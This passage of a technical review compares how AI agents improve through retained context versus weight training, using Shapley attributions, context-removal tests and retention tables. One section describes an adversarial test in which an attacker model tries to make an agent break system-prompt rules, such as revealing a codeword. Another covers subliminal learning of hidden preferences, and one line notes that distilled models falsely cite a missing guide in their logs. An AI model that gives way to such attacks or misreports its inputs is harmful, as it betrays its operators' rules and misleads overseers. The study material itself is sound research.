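The best context policy raised success from 28.8% to 49.4%, a gain of 20.6 points. GRPO alone raised it to 37.0%, a gain of 8.2 points. If the gains were additive, the hybrid of the two would have reached 57.6%. It reached 51.6%, so the interaction is −6.0 points. GRPO added only 2.2 points for an agent that already had retained experience, compared with 8.2 points for an agent without it.

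Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because training can't fix an attempt that context has already fixed. The baseline failed 71.2% of the time, GRPO alone 63.0%, and context alone 50.6%. If training and context had removed failures independently, the hybrid would have failed 71.2 × (63.0/71.2) × (50.6/71.2) = 44.8% of the time and succeeded 55.2% of the time. This accounts for about 2.4 of the 6 missing points, though the calculation is rough because it treats averages over very different tasks as if they were one task. The rest of the shortfall suggests that context and training tended to fix the same failures, or that they sometimes interfered with each other.

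How much of the hybrid's 22.8-point gain belongs to each? If context comes first, it gets 20.6 points and the weights get 2.2. If the weights come first, they get 8.2 and context gets 14.6. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages over the possible orders:

context: (20.6 + 14.6)/2 = 17.6

weights: (8.2 + 2.2)/2 = 5.2

The two values add up to the whole gain, and neither component gets an advantage from being listed first. But giving both orders equal weight is a convention. A company whose agent already keeps its past attempts, and which is deciding whether to pay for training as well, should look at the 2.2 points rather than the average of 5.2. If a company isn't allowed to retain its customers' records as text, the 8.2 points are more useful to it than the average.

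The split between context and weights also depends on the exact components. With the policy that keeps the best attempts and then stops admitting new ones, GRPO added 6.3 points on top of context, and its Shapley value is about 7.3 points, or 35% of the total gain of 21.0. Its share is 23% with the best context policy and the same model, tasks and training rule. The split varies even more between environments. This table uses the best context policy and GRPO, and the last two columns are Shapley values in points.

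| Environment | Neither | Context | Weights | Both | Interaction | Credit to context | Credit to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13.4% | 33.4% | 21.8% | 37.6% | −4.2 | 18 | 6 |
| Apps | 57.7% | 78.2% | 61.3% | 74.5% | −7.3 | 17 | 0 |
| Laboratory | 15.6% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 58.1% | −11.3 | 32 | 11 |
| Database | 28.5% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 36.3% | −1.0 | 4 | 4 |

On the app tasks, GRPO raised the score of an agent without retained experience by nearly 4 points and lowered the score of an agent with it by about as much, so its average effect was about zero. On the database, training and context helped about equally, and their gains mostly added together. It makes sense to report all four scores (with and without training, each with and without retained experience) so that readers can calculate the difference that answers their question.

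### What the agents did differently

Mirtaheri and colleagues also counted the agents' actions. Agents with past attempts in their context spent fewer turns reading the software's code, soon almost stopped looking up how the apps worked, and looked around the laboratory less. Even their successful attempts were shorter than the baseline's. Agents trained with GRPO that kept no past attempts explored nearly as much as the baseline, although they succeeded more often. Context therefore seems to have saved the agents from rediscovering things that don't change, such as which command moves a file.

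Some of the steps they skipped were specific to the task. On the database, for example, they skipped the exploratory queries mentioned earlier, which would have let them test a repair. With GRPO added, the share of attempts that included a query fell at first and then recovered towards the baseline's. In the other environments, the hybrid also more often reran the same test after editing code, read back the data after changing it in an app, and inspected a substance while heating it. It still rarely looked up familiar material.

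In one run, the last app task was to split a $119 electricity bill with three roommates. In its first attempt, the agent with context alone found all three roommates but requested the wrong amount, $31.25, from each and submitted. The hybrid divided 119 by 4, requested $29.75 from each, read the three requests back and then submitted. The agent with context alone succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts, and the hybrid succeeded in all 16. But the hybrid checked the final state in only 7 of its attempts, so checking can't fully explain its success.

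But a check helps only if the agent can recognize a wrong result. On a database task about counting orders, the hybrid with GRPO ran a query in every attempt and solved the task in 2 of 16, while the hybrid with SDPO never ran one and solved it in 6. In the GRPO hybrid's first attempt, the query returned a total of 9. The agent submitted the same query, and the grader rejected it because it didn't handle tied timestamps.

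The behavioural evidence therefore at most suggests why GRPO helped. Mirtaheri and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning corrects habits that the context encourages but the current task doesn't reward. They suspect SDPO does this less well because its teacher is given a successful attempt or the grader's feedback, so the teacher has less need to explore, and the student learns to imitate it. They say both ideas need testing by making agents check, or preventing them from checking, and seeing whether success changes.

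### What the design leaves uncontrolled

All 15 agents used the same kind of feedback, but not the same amount. For each task, GRPO trained on 32 attempts in eight optimizer steps, while SDPO trained on 48 attempts in three steps. The context policies also had 32 attempts, but could keep at most two per task and needed no training computation. The results therefore compare complete procedures, and don't show that GRPO is a better rule than SDPO, or that text is a better store than weights, when experience and computation are equal.

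Choosing the best of four context policies after seeing the results also slightly favours context, because GRPO had only one configuration. Averaged over all four policies, context alone reached 46.8% and context with GRPO reached 49.8%. The interaction is then −5.2 instead of −6.0, so the selection makes little difference here.

A harder problem is that each agent creates its own experience. A hybrid that succeeds more often because of its training has more successful attempts to put in its context, and it trains with those attempts there. The 2.2 points that GRPO adds therefore include any gain from better memories. Only swapping components between finished agents could separate the effect of the weights from that of the memories. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran some tests of this kind, which the next section covers.

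The experiment also used short streams and one small model with its reasoning mode turned off. Results for a single task order varied enough that small differences should be interpreted cautiously. Few deployed agents get 16 fresh attempts at the same job, each starting from an identical environment. For example, an employee who asks for last month's revenue expects one answer. GRPO can't learn from a single attempt because it has no group to compare it with.

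### A task on which weight updates won

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite result with an agent that gets no such repeats. The agent, built on Qwen3-8B, must follow a system prompt with several strict rules, such as never revealing a codeword and always answering in formal English. A second model plays an attacker and has up to three messages to make the agent break a rule. The attacker adapts using feedback on its earlier attempts, so a defence that works once may fail the next time. The agent faces a stream of 100 of these scenarios, in five blocks of 20.

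One version of the agent accumulated feedback from earlier scenarios in its system prompt. Three others used that experience to train an adapter, each with a different method. After each block, the experimenters saved a checkpoint and tested it on every block. The untrained model without feedback defended itself successfully 27.2% of the time. At the end of the stream, the version with feedback in context succeeded 24.1% of the time, slightly below the unadapted model. The trained versions reached 43.9% with REINFORCE++ and 49.0% with PPO, both forms of reinforcement learning, and 75.2% with SDPO.

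The final scores cover scenarios that the agents had already trained on. Each checkpoint's score on later blocks is a fairer comparison with test-then-train scoring, and on that measure SDPO averaged 61.2% and context 28.3%. These averages come from nine trials, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to luck. No hybrid arm combined training with feedback in context, so it is unknown whether that feedback would have added anything to the trained agent or how the two interact.

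SDPO did best here, although it had lowered the average in the Apple experiment. The implementations differ in several ways, including how much they reuse experience. Fallah and colleagues keep each piece of experience in a buffer and can reuse it until it is 50 training steps old, while the Apple experiment used each attempt once. When they shortened the limit to one step, SDPO's final score fell from 75.2% to 45.3%. Reuse therefore accounts for a large part of the result, but even the weaker version did far better than context.

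### Methods that change both together

Several other teams have trained a model while improving the text or software around it. Their results help explain when the interaction is positive, though none reproduces the Apple design exactly.

*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternates between updating a model's weights and changing its harness. In the first phase, the model trains on its own successful attempts. In the second, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, reads the logs and rewrites the harness, including its prompts, its handling of tool results and its rules for stopping. The scores below are accuracies on test questions.

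| Task | Harness only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need a document search | 38.3% | 38.3% | 48.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 0.4% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Chess puzzles | 19.8% | 22.2% | 29.8% |

In mathematics, a better harness added at most 0.4 points to the original model's score, since no model can score below zero. It added 9.4 points to the trained model's score, so the interaction is at least +9 points. Judging by the logs, this is probably because almost every response with fixed weights ran out of tokens before it reached an answer, which no rewriting of the harness could fix. Training alone cut the share of truncated responses from 95.8% to 30.8%. An evaluator who had tested the harness only with the original weights might have concluded that it was not useful for mathematics.

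The joint runs had the full training budget of one arm plus the full search budget of the other, so the comparison looks unfair. Kim and colleagues therefore also tested doing all the training first and then all the harness search, with the same two budgets. That version reached 43.0% on search questions and 15.6% in mathematics, so the extra budget doesn't explain the joint result. Alternating in small steps seems to matter, perhaps because a long phase of training fits the model too closely to a harness that is about to change. They report each method's best test score at any point in its run, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

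*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) alternates reinforcement learning with GEPA, which rewrites the system prompt based on past attempts. For one task, checking factual claims against several documents, the paper reports enough numbers to fill in the four arms in two ways. The first uses agents that adapted separately. The second takes one finished hybrid and removes its prompt, its trained weights or both.

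| | Neither | Prompt only | Weights only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that adapted separately | 2.6% | 10.1% | 19.7% | 22.9% | −4.3 |
| One finished hybrid, parts removed | about 2.5% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 21.2% | about +1.5 |

The interaction changes sign between the two rows, although the method and task are the same, mainly because the weights-only scores differ. The rows also use slightly different scoring, and the untouched model's score in the second row comes from elsewhere in the paper. A model trained without the evolving prompts scored 16.4% under the second row's scoring, while the hybrid's weights scored 11.6% with the original prompt restored. The hybrid probably never had to learn in its weights what its prompt already supplied. Removing that prompt therefore makes training look less useful than it would have been on its own, so an evaluator has to say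 whether a weights-only score comes from a model trained without evolving prompts or from a hybrid with its evolved prompt removed.

The order of adaptation also mattered. When Tiwari and colleagues found a good prompt first, froze it and then trained the model, the agent reached 19.3%, no better than with training alone. The prompt had raised the original model's score by 7.5 points, but this benefit had disappeared by the end of training, apparently because the model had learned the same things from its rewards. On a set of mathematics problems, almost all of the hybrid's improvement, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from changes to the weights.

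Weights and harness can also become mismatched. In *JoMoHa*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to do household tasks in a text simulation and another to write its harness, alternating between the two in long phases. Success rose from 83.0% to 90.5% and then fell to 31.5%. They then tested one saved harness with an earlier and a later version of the weights. The harness lowered the earlier model's success rate by 4 points, from 82.5% to 78.5%, and the later model's by 17 points, from 48.0% to 31.0%. In one task, the harness failed to register that the agent had already cleaned a sponge and kept sending the later model back to clean it until time ran out. The earlier model finished that task under the same harness. With the harness, success fell 47.5 points between the two versions, of which 34.5 came from the model itself getting worse and 13 from its poorer fit with the harness.

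In *MetaClaw*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the setting closest to an ordinary office job. Their agent edits files and answers questions about procedures over 30 simulated workdays. After the agent fails, a language model writes short instructions, called skills, which go into the prompt immediately. Reinforcement learning on later attempts updates an adapter when the user is away. With Kimi-K2.5, accuracy was 21.4% without adaptation, 28.3% with skills alone and 40.6% with skills and training.

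There is no weights-only arm, so we can't simply credit 6.9 points to the skills and 12.3 to the training. The result for that arm could lie anywhere. Training's Shapley value would be about 6 of the 19.2 points if training without skills had achieved nothing, and about 16 if it had reached 40.6%. The share of files that passed every check stayed at 2.0% with skills alone and rose to 16.5% with both, so the skills weren't sufficient for that improvement, though they may still have been necessary. Xia and colleagues describe one case in which skills supplied the right date format but the agent kept leaving out a required field until it had trained.

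### Why the results conflict

Context beat weight updates in the Apple experiment but lost badly in *CLaaS*, and these results are the hardest to reconcile. The two tasks require different things of the agent. In the app environment, a successful past attempt contains the exact commands needed for the next task, and the agent can copy them. In the adversarial task, each scenario has new combinations of rules and a new attack, so the agent mostly needs a firm habit of obeying the system prompt under pressure. Fallah and colleagues argue that past attacks give a defender limited help, because the defender must keep every rule while the attacker needs to find only one gap.

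The context arms also differed greatly in quality. Mirtaheri's agents could replay whole attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens, and the best policy kept only successes. The defender in *CLaaS* had a prompt limit of 20,000 tokens. It received past attack messages with the verdict and feedback on each, but not its own earlier answers, so it never saw a complete example of a good defence. Its prompt also filled with text designed to make it misbehave, under a warning not to obey it. A design like this could fail even on a task where well-chosen context would work. Fallah and colleagues also did not test a fixed instruction stating the general lesson that user messages may be attacks and the system's rules come first. SDPO's teacher received much the same lesson in its feedback after every failure.

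Whether context or training appears to help more may also depend on the length of the stream and how it is scored. Context can help on the next task, while the gains from training take time to build up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over 40 tasks context adds a steady 20 points and training adds an amount that climbs evenly from 0 to 30. Context then has the higher average gain, 20 points to 15, but training has the higher gain at the end, 30 to 20. Mirtaheri and colleagues report the average over the stream, while Fallah and colleagues emphasize the final checkpoint. In a separate 14-day test in *MetaClaw*, the benefit of training also came late. The share of file tasks completed was about 9% over the first four days and rose sharply after day 8.

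The Apple experiment provides some support for this. GRPO alone slightly beat the best context policy only on the database stream, which was twice as long as the others. The retained attempts also covered less of the stream as it grew. Before the last database task, an agent that kept the best attempts under the FIFO rule still had about 19 of the 43 earlier tasks in its context. Adding GRPO to the best context policy gained 6.4 points on a larger set of 32 software tasks and 4.3 points on a larger set of 64 database tasks, compared with 4.2 and 3.6 on the original software and database streams. Each larger set had only one task order, so this evidence is weak.

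But stream length doesn't explain the *CLaaS* result. Fallah and colleagues report that SDPO already did very well on unseen scenarios after the first block of only 20, which is fewer than the number of tasks in any of Mirtaheri's four streams. The amount of experience doesn't explain it either, since GRPO in the Apple experiment learned from 32 attempts at every task.

The joint methods differ from both experiments in the resources they use. In *WHALE*, the weights-only arm had more than 16,000 training questions for each type of task, and the harness search used a much stronger model. Those conditions are closer to preparing a model for release than to an agent learning on the job from a few dozen tasks. The results show what training can add when data are plentiful, but they are weak evidence of how a company's database agent would perform after its first 40 questions.

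The nature of the task and the weak context arm therefore seem the most likely reasons for the conflict, but nobody has tested them separately. An experiment could give the defender in *CLaaS* complete successful defences and a fixed instruction about attacks, within the same 76,000-token limit, and add a hybrid arm. If context then performed as well as training, the original result was mostly due to a poor choice of what to retain. If context still performed much worse, that would be good evidence that some lessons are much easier to teach a small model through training than through text.

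## Taking the context away to see what remains

A company usually has only one agent to examine. If its database agent has kept notes and trained an adapter for two months, the company can't go back and run versions that did only one of these or neither. It can still use a context removal test, in which an evaluator runs the adapted agent without its retained experience and measures how much of the improvement is left.

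### Running the test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Save everything the agent carries from one task to the next. For the database agent, this means the adapter, the notes, and any index or trained component that retrieves them.
2. Freeze the saved copy, so that nothing it does during the test changes its notes or weights. Otherwise a version that starts with an empty notes folder could fill it again within a few questions.
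3. Run the copy on the same questions in four versions: with both parts, with the adapter but no notes, with the notes but the original weights, and with neither.
4. Keep the harness, the database and the number of attempts the same in all four.

In a hypothetical example, an agent answers 60% of questions correctly without its adapter or notes, 66% with the adapter alone, 70% with the notes alone and 75% with both. Removing the notes keeps 6 of the 15 points of improvement and loses 9, while removing the adapter keeps 10 and loses 5. The separate gains of 6 and 10 points add up to more than 15 because the effects of the two parts overlap, as they do with agents that adapt separately.

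The version with neither part needs a fresh run even if the company has an old baseline score. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran their removal test in two rounds and measured the untouched model each time. It scored 30.8% in one round and 26.8% in the other on the same database tasks. An evaluator who used the baseline from the wrong round could have created or hidden an effect of 4 percentage points.

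### What remained of the Apple agents

Mirtaheri and colleagues analyzed the components of eight of their hybrid agents, two from each environment. All eight combined GRPO with the Prefix rule, which stops adding past attempts once the space for them is full. In each environment, one agent had kept its best attempts and the other had kept only successful ones. They reran each agent on the tasks it had just worked through.

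On the software bugs, the agent that had kept its best attempts solved 43.8% with both its adapted weights and its memory, 32.1% with the adapted weights alone, and 23.6% with the memory on the original weights. The untouched model solved 13.4% when it went through the same stream. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have survived without the memory. On the app tasks, the adapted weights alone did worse than the untouched model under both policies, while the memory alone kept most of the complete agent's performance. In the laboratory and database environments, the adapted weights alone stayed above the baseline. The complete agent beat either part alone in all eight cases.

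The experimenters then tested the complete agents, and their memory and adapted weights separately, in environments where they had not worked before. Memory from each of the other three environments raised success on the software bugs and lowered it on the app tasks. The complete agents showed the same pattern, while the results for the adapted weights alone were mixed. It is surprising that records of melting-point measurements helped an agent fix a Python library. The memory may have helped by showing what a finished attempt looks like, since the original model often ran out of turns before submitting anything. If so, some of the benefit of the software agent's own memory may also be unrelated to the code it describes.

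These results are much weaker evidence than the main experiment. They come from one task order, with a single agent for each policy and environment, so nobody knows how much another order would change them. The agents had also already trained on 32 attempts at every task in their own environment, so the 32.1% could include fixes memorized in the weights.

### Why the weights look better on familiar tasks

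When Mirtaheri and colleagues scored each software bug on first encounter, context contributed more than weight updates. The comparison below uses the same task order and policy for keeping attempts.

| Software bugs | Context only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| On first encounter, during the stream | 29.0% | 22.4% | 32.7% |
| On the same bugs again, after the stream | 23.6% | 32.1% | 43.8% |

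The complete agent led the agent without context by 10.3 points on first encounter and by 11.7 in the removal test, so the value of the context hardly changed. But its lead over the version without trained weights grew from 3.7 points to 20.2.

The most likely reason is that the adapter had trained on all 22 bugs by the end, while the memory covered only a few of them. Whole attempts at software bugs are long, and under this policy the context was full by the fifth bug in every run. So for most bugs in the removal test, the adapter had trained on the bug and the memory contained nothing about it. A policy that replaced old attempts with new ones would have left a different memory at the end of the stream, and might have changed how much the memory contributed relative to the adapter.

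The removal test also uses only the final adapter, whereas first-encounter scores average over the whole stream, including early bugs attempted before the adapter had learned much. Finally, the context-only and weights-only scores in the first row come from agents that adapted separately, while those in the second row come from parts of one hybrid agent.

A company that wants to know what helps with next week's new questions should look at the row of first-encounter scores. The removal test is more useful to a company that has to delete its agent's notes and wants to know what the agent can still do without them.

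### When the weights did learn but fail without the context

A low score without the context doesn't prove that training taught the model nothing. The model may have learned something it can use only when a similar context is present.

*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's performance without a written guide can depend on whether the guide was in its input during training. The researchers had a small model carry out simulated household tasks with the guide in its context, then trained copies of the model on its successful attempts. One copy trained with the guide still in the input, and another trained on the same attempts with the guide deleted. They tested both copies without the guide. When they trained adapters on a four-billion-parameter model, the untrained model succeeded on 39.4% of tasks, the copy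 trained with the guide on 51.8%, and the copy trained without it on 80.3%.

The same attempts therefore produced an apparent gain of either 12 or 41 points. Across two model sizes and three kinds of task, deleting the guide during training raised the later score by 11.0 to 28.8 points when only adapters were trained, and by 3.8 to 8.0 points when all the weights were trained. The Apple hybrids trained adapters with their past attempts in the context, which is closer to keeping the guide, the arrangement that did worse here.

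A removal test can't distinguish between two explanations for such a failure. One is that the weights never learned the material because the context already supplied it. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) taught models invented facts, such as a new operation called "addiplication" that turns x and y into (x + y) · y. The models could learn these facts from practice questions and answers, but they learned almost nothing when the training text stated the fact before each question. Park and colleagues suggest that stating the fact first makes the right answer easy to predict, which leaves little error for training to correct.

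The other explanation is that the new behaviour was learned in the weights but depends on a cue. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) examines models that acquire a preference, such as one for wolves, by training on another model's outputs. The preference tended to weaken or disappear when the experimenters changed or removed the system prompt used in training. That prompt contained only a description of the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud. Removing it took away no information about wolves, so the preference must have been in the weights.

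Something similar may have happened to the app agents. An agent trained on the same app stream without any context scored 62.8%, slightly above the untouched model's 60.7%, but the hybrids scored below the untouched model once their memory was removed. The hybrids had rarely needed to look up how the apps worked during training, because their context contained examples. If training strengthened the habit of acting without looking things up, that habit would have hurt them once the examples were gone, even if it helped before. The published averages can't confirm this, but logs of the weights-only runs could.

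### Memory from another agent, and memorized answers

The version with memory alone also has a problem, because the original model has to use experience from a differently trained agent. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how much the source of the experience matters. Their smallest model won 7.3% of games of Frozen Lake, in which a player crosses a grid without falling into holes. Lessons from its own games raised this to 23.8%, but lessons from a larger model's games raised it to only 18.0%. The larger model's lessons may describe strategies that the smaller one can't carry out.

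The Apple results suggest that the problem may still arise between a hybrid and its original model, even though they differ less than two models of different sizes. With the hybrid's memory, the original model solved 23.6% of the bugs that the hybrid had already met. An agent with fixed weights that had collected its own memory solved 29.0% of bugs on first encounter. The memory-only score is therefore a poor estimate of what the agent could have achieved if it had never trained. Measuring that requires a separate context-only agent, which a company would have to set up in advance.

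Memorized answers cause the opposite error by making the weights look better than they are, as may have happened with the software bugs. The memory can also look better than it is if it contains a successful attempt at the same bug. Retesting the agent on tasks from the stream can't distinguish skill from reuse of these answers.

### Replacing the context, holding tasks back and freezing the weights

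An evaluator can replace the notes instead of deleting them. The database agent could get notes on another database, matched to the agent's own notes as in the earlier controls. Mirtaheri and colleagues propose such a comparison, in which the same updated weights run with their experience retained, replaced and removed. Suppose the adapted agent scores 75% with its own notes, 72% with replacements and 66% with none. The facts in its notes then seem to add about 3 points, and the other 6 depend on having some notes of a familiar kind.

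The original model should also run with the replacement notes, because they can help even a model that has never trained. Replacing the notes doesn't completely solve the problem of missing cues. In the experiments on subliminal learning, a different system prompt could weaken the effect just as an empty one could, so the replacement should closely resemble the original.

To deal with memorized answers, the evaluator needs tasks the agent has never attempted, drawn from the same environment. With 60 database questions, the evaluator could keep 20 out of the stream and use only those for the removal test. If the adapter still beats the original weights on those 20, the gain can't come from repeating old queries word for word.

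A held-out test needs enough possible tasks that the agent is unlikely to have seen the same ones in training. Dong and colleagues tested their Frozen Lake agents on 128 held-out maps, but the grid has only nine squares, with the start and the goal in fixed corners, which leaves 21 ways to place two holes. The test must have repeated layouts, and the agents had probably seen nearly all of them in more than a thousand training games. Their other game, Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box to a target on a larger grid, is a better test because it has far more layouts.

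Another control tests when the weights learned. In the Apple experiment, the software agents' memory stopped growing by the fifth bug, so only the weights could change from the sixth onward. On those later bugs, agents that kept their best attempts solved 39.2% with fixed weights and 43.5% with GRPO. The adapter's training on the first few bugs could account for the whole difference, so this result doesn't show that the hybrids kept learning after their memory was full.

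To test whether training still helps the hybrid after its memory fills up, an evaluator could copy it at that point, freeze the copy's weights, and let both continue through the stream. If the agent that keeps training then pulls ahead, its lead would come from what it learned after the copy was made. Mirtaheri and colleagues say that this control is necessary but did not run it. It would work equally well for a company that wants to know whether its database agent learned anything in its second month, as long as the company saved a checkpoint at the end of the first.

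### Training a model to act without its context

Context distillation trains a model to act the same way without a context as it did with one. An agent trained this way should pass the removal test, because that is the purpose of the training. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) presents the technique as a general method for moving instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning into the weights. In the household experiment, the copy trained with its guide deleted is a simple case of this.

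Newer versions work like the self-distillation described earlier, with the agent's notes as the teacher's extra information. A student copy of the database agent's model writes a query without the note about the moved revenue table, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a teacher copy that has read the note. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, minimize

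L(θ) = average over t of KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | c, x, y_<t) )

Here x is the task, c is the context, y_<t is what the student has written before token t, and π_T is the teacher. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The method is "on-policy" because the student writes y, the text it trains on, whereas in off-policy distillation the teacher writes that text.

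Ye and colleagues applied this to lessons that a model had written after working through problems. Dong and colleagues turned it into a cycle in which a deployed model plays games and writes down lessons, training distils the lessons into its weights, and the new version plays again and writes better ones. The lessons alone eventually stopped helping as the context filled up, but distillation let the model keep improving.

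A simple measure of how much of the context's benefit survives is

share surviving = (trained, without context − original) / (original with context − original)

The last column below applies this formula to the published scores.

| Source | Task | Original | With context | Trained, without context | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Mathematics | 75.0% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 181% |
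| Ye and colleagues | Frozen Lake | 6.3% | 20.2% | 26.5% | 145% |
| Ye and colleagues | Sokoban | 9.4% | 48.4% | 53.9% | 114% |
| Dong and colleagues | Frozen Lake | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% | 144% |
| Dong and colleagues | Sokoban | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% | 130% |
| Dong and colleagues | Sokoban, raw records of games | 7.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% | 9% |

Whenever the context consisted of written lessons, more than 100% of the benefit remained after the context was removed. Moving the lessons into the weights can't fully explain a share above 100%. Both teams point out that the student also practises on problems that weren't used to write the lessons, so it has more to learn from. Ye and colleagues' figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they chose the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy. Dong and colleagues always used the last checkpoint and still found shares above 100%.

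Almost none of the benefit remained when the context was the raw record of past games, although the benefit was small to begin with. The result also depends on the training method. On Sokoban, Ye and colleagues reached 53.9% with a teacher whose weights stayed fixed, but only 18.8% when the teacher's weights changed along with the student's. An agent with good notes can therefore fail a removal test because its developer distilled them badly.

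The benefit also varies with problem difficulty, which averages don't show. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, sorted mathematics problems by how often a model solved them in 128 attempts without help. On-policy distillation kept a substantial part of the context's benefit on problems the model already solved more than 60% of the time. On problems it had never solved, the context helped the teacher greatly, but the student hardly improved. Off-policy distillation did much better on those problems, including a separate set the student had not trained on.

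Hao and colleagues attribute this to on-policy training, in which the teacher can only correct text the student produces, so it has little chance to teach the end of a solution the student never begins. In another test, which used made-up facts, on-policy students took longer to learn long answers than short ones, while off-policy students learned answers of every length quickly. For a database agent, distillation may therefore fail on the questions that most needed a note. An evaluator should report removal scores separately for questions the original model could sometimes answer and questions it could never answer.

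### When the context comes back

After distillation, an agent may do worse with its old context than without it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found this pattern in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task. Two of them show what happens to the four scores:

| Task | Neither | Context only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 60.0% | 73.2% | 74.8% | 65.3% |
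| Sokoban | 5.5% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 40.6% |

On the medical questions, restoring the prompt lowered the trained model's score by 9.5 points and turned 15.7% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The same prompt had raised the original model's score by 13.2 points and supplied what the weights later learned. An evaluator who compared only the last two columns would miss this benefit and conclude that the context was harmful. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to the training objective, which rewards good answers without the context and places no constraint on answers with it. Penalizing differences between answers with and without the context reduced the damage in 12 of the 14 cases. Each result comes from a single training run, so the individual figures are uncertain.

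Distillation can also mislead an evaluator who reads the agent's logs, because they might suggest that the guide was never removed. When Liu and colleagues trained all of a model's weights with the guide deleted, the model referred to the missing guide in 12.2 to 46.0% of test attempts, depending on the model and task. For example, it wrote that it was creating a file "as described in the guidance" when its context contained none. The only reliable way to check the removal is to read the harness's record of the exact input.

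### Separating the notes from the practice

A removal test shows where an improvement is stored, but not what produced it. If a distilled agent does well without its notes, the improvement is in its weights, but it may have come from the notes, from ordinary practice during training, or from both.

Some methods compare an agent's performance with and without context during training. *SKILL0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that starts with written skills in the context and removes them as they stop helping the agent, until none are left. *SKILLC* (2026) uses the gap between attempts with and without skills to give more credit to successes without them. Tested without skills, its agent succeeded on 90.6% of household tasks, compared with 85.9% for the earlier method. These scores measure how well an agent performs without skills, but not how much the skills contributed to that performance.

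In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the untrained model succeeded on 67.5% of household tasks with the guide in its context, and the best distilled versions reached about 85% without it. This gain doesn't establish on its own that the guide moved into the weights, because ordinary practice can also take a model past its score with the guide. A copy that trained with GRPO and never saw the guide reached 92.0%.

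They also ran a control that separates the two sources better. They trained one copy of the model on 773 successful attempts it had made without the guide, and another on the same number of successful attempts made with the guide, which they deleted from the training input. Tested without the guide, the copies scored 54.7% and 82.5%, compared with 39.4% for the untrained model. Training on unaided successes added about 15 points, and using attempts made with the guide added another 28. A company that distils its agent's notes could run the same control by training a second adapter on an equal number of successful queries that the agent wrote without the notes.

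## Testing whether the improvement lasts and carries over to new tasks

If the sales-database agent still does better after an evaluator takes its notes away, at least part of the improvement is in its weights. But training on another database could erase that improvement, or it might help only with the kinds of sales question the agent has already seen. A retention test checks for the first problem by repeating the original tasks after the agent has done other work. A transfer test checks for the second by using tasks that the agent has never attempted but that share structure with its old ones, such as questions about a warehouse database with the same naming rules. A third test checks that abilities unrelated to the job, such as writing an email or refusing a dangerous request, have not become worse.

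An agent usually forgets because of what happens between two measurements, such as further training, hundreds of new notes, or a summary that drops an old lesson. A delay alone seldom makes it forget, because stored weights and files don't change on their own. An agent that sits idle for a month should score about the same if nobody changes its model or its surroundings. A retention test should therefore have the agent do realistic work between the two measurements.

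### Scoring every task after every stage

The standard method divides the agent's experience into stages. After each stage, the evaluator freezes a copy of the agent and scores it on held-out tasks from every stage, including those the agent hasn't reached. R_i,j is the score on stage j's tasks after the agent has finished stage i, and row 0 holds the original agent's scores. Here is an invented example in which the agent works on three databases in turn, with scores in percent.

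| | Sales | Warehouse | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any stage | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| After sales | 78 | 56 | 43 |
| After warehouse | 72 | 74 | 49 |
| After payroll | 69 | 70 | 66 |

The table yields the two measures introduced earlier, backward transfer for forgetting and forward transfer for a head start on new tasks. With K stages,

backward transfer = average of (R_K,k − R_k,k) for k = 1 to K − 1

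forward transfer = average of (R_k−1,k − R_0,k) for k = 2 to K

In the example, backward transfer is [(69 − 78) + (70 − 74)]/2 = −6.5 points, and forward transfer is [(56 − 50) + (49 − 40)]/2 = +7.5 points. The agent forgot some of what it had learned, but its earlier work helped it start out better on each new database.

Neither number is enough without the table. A backward transfer of −6.5 doesn't show that the agent's final score on sales questions is still 9 points above where it started. An agent that never learns anything has a backward transfer of zero, which is better than the example agent's. The scores just after each stage (78, 74 and 66) show whether the agent had learned anything it could later forget.

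Forward transfer also needs a control, because practice on any database might teach the agent to write tidier queries. An evaluator can give another copy of the agent the same amount of unrelated work and compare the two copies' scores on the warehouse questions. If the agent has both notes and trained weights, it makes sense to fill in the table twice, once with the notes as they stood at the end of each stage and once without them. The table measures retention more directly than the stability score in *Continual Learning Bench*, because filling it in involves retesting the old tasks.

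### Eight methods and four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, uses such a table to compare eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with its reasoning mode off. Two change only text: GEPA rewrites the system prompt, and ACE edits a playbook. Four train all the model's weights: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, SDPO, and SDFT, a form of self-distillation in which the previous stage's model acts as the teacher. The last two are Cartridges and In-Place TTT.

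The name SDPO refers to two different methods, so readers comparing papers can infer little about one from results for the other. Here it stands for a method that trains the model to prefer its higher-scoring answers to its lower-scoring ones. In the Apple experiment, Mirtaheri and colleagues used the same abbreviation for self-distillation.

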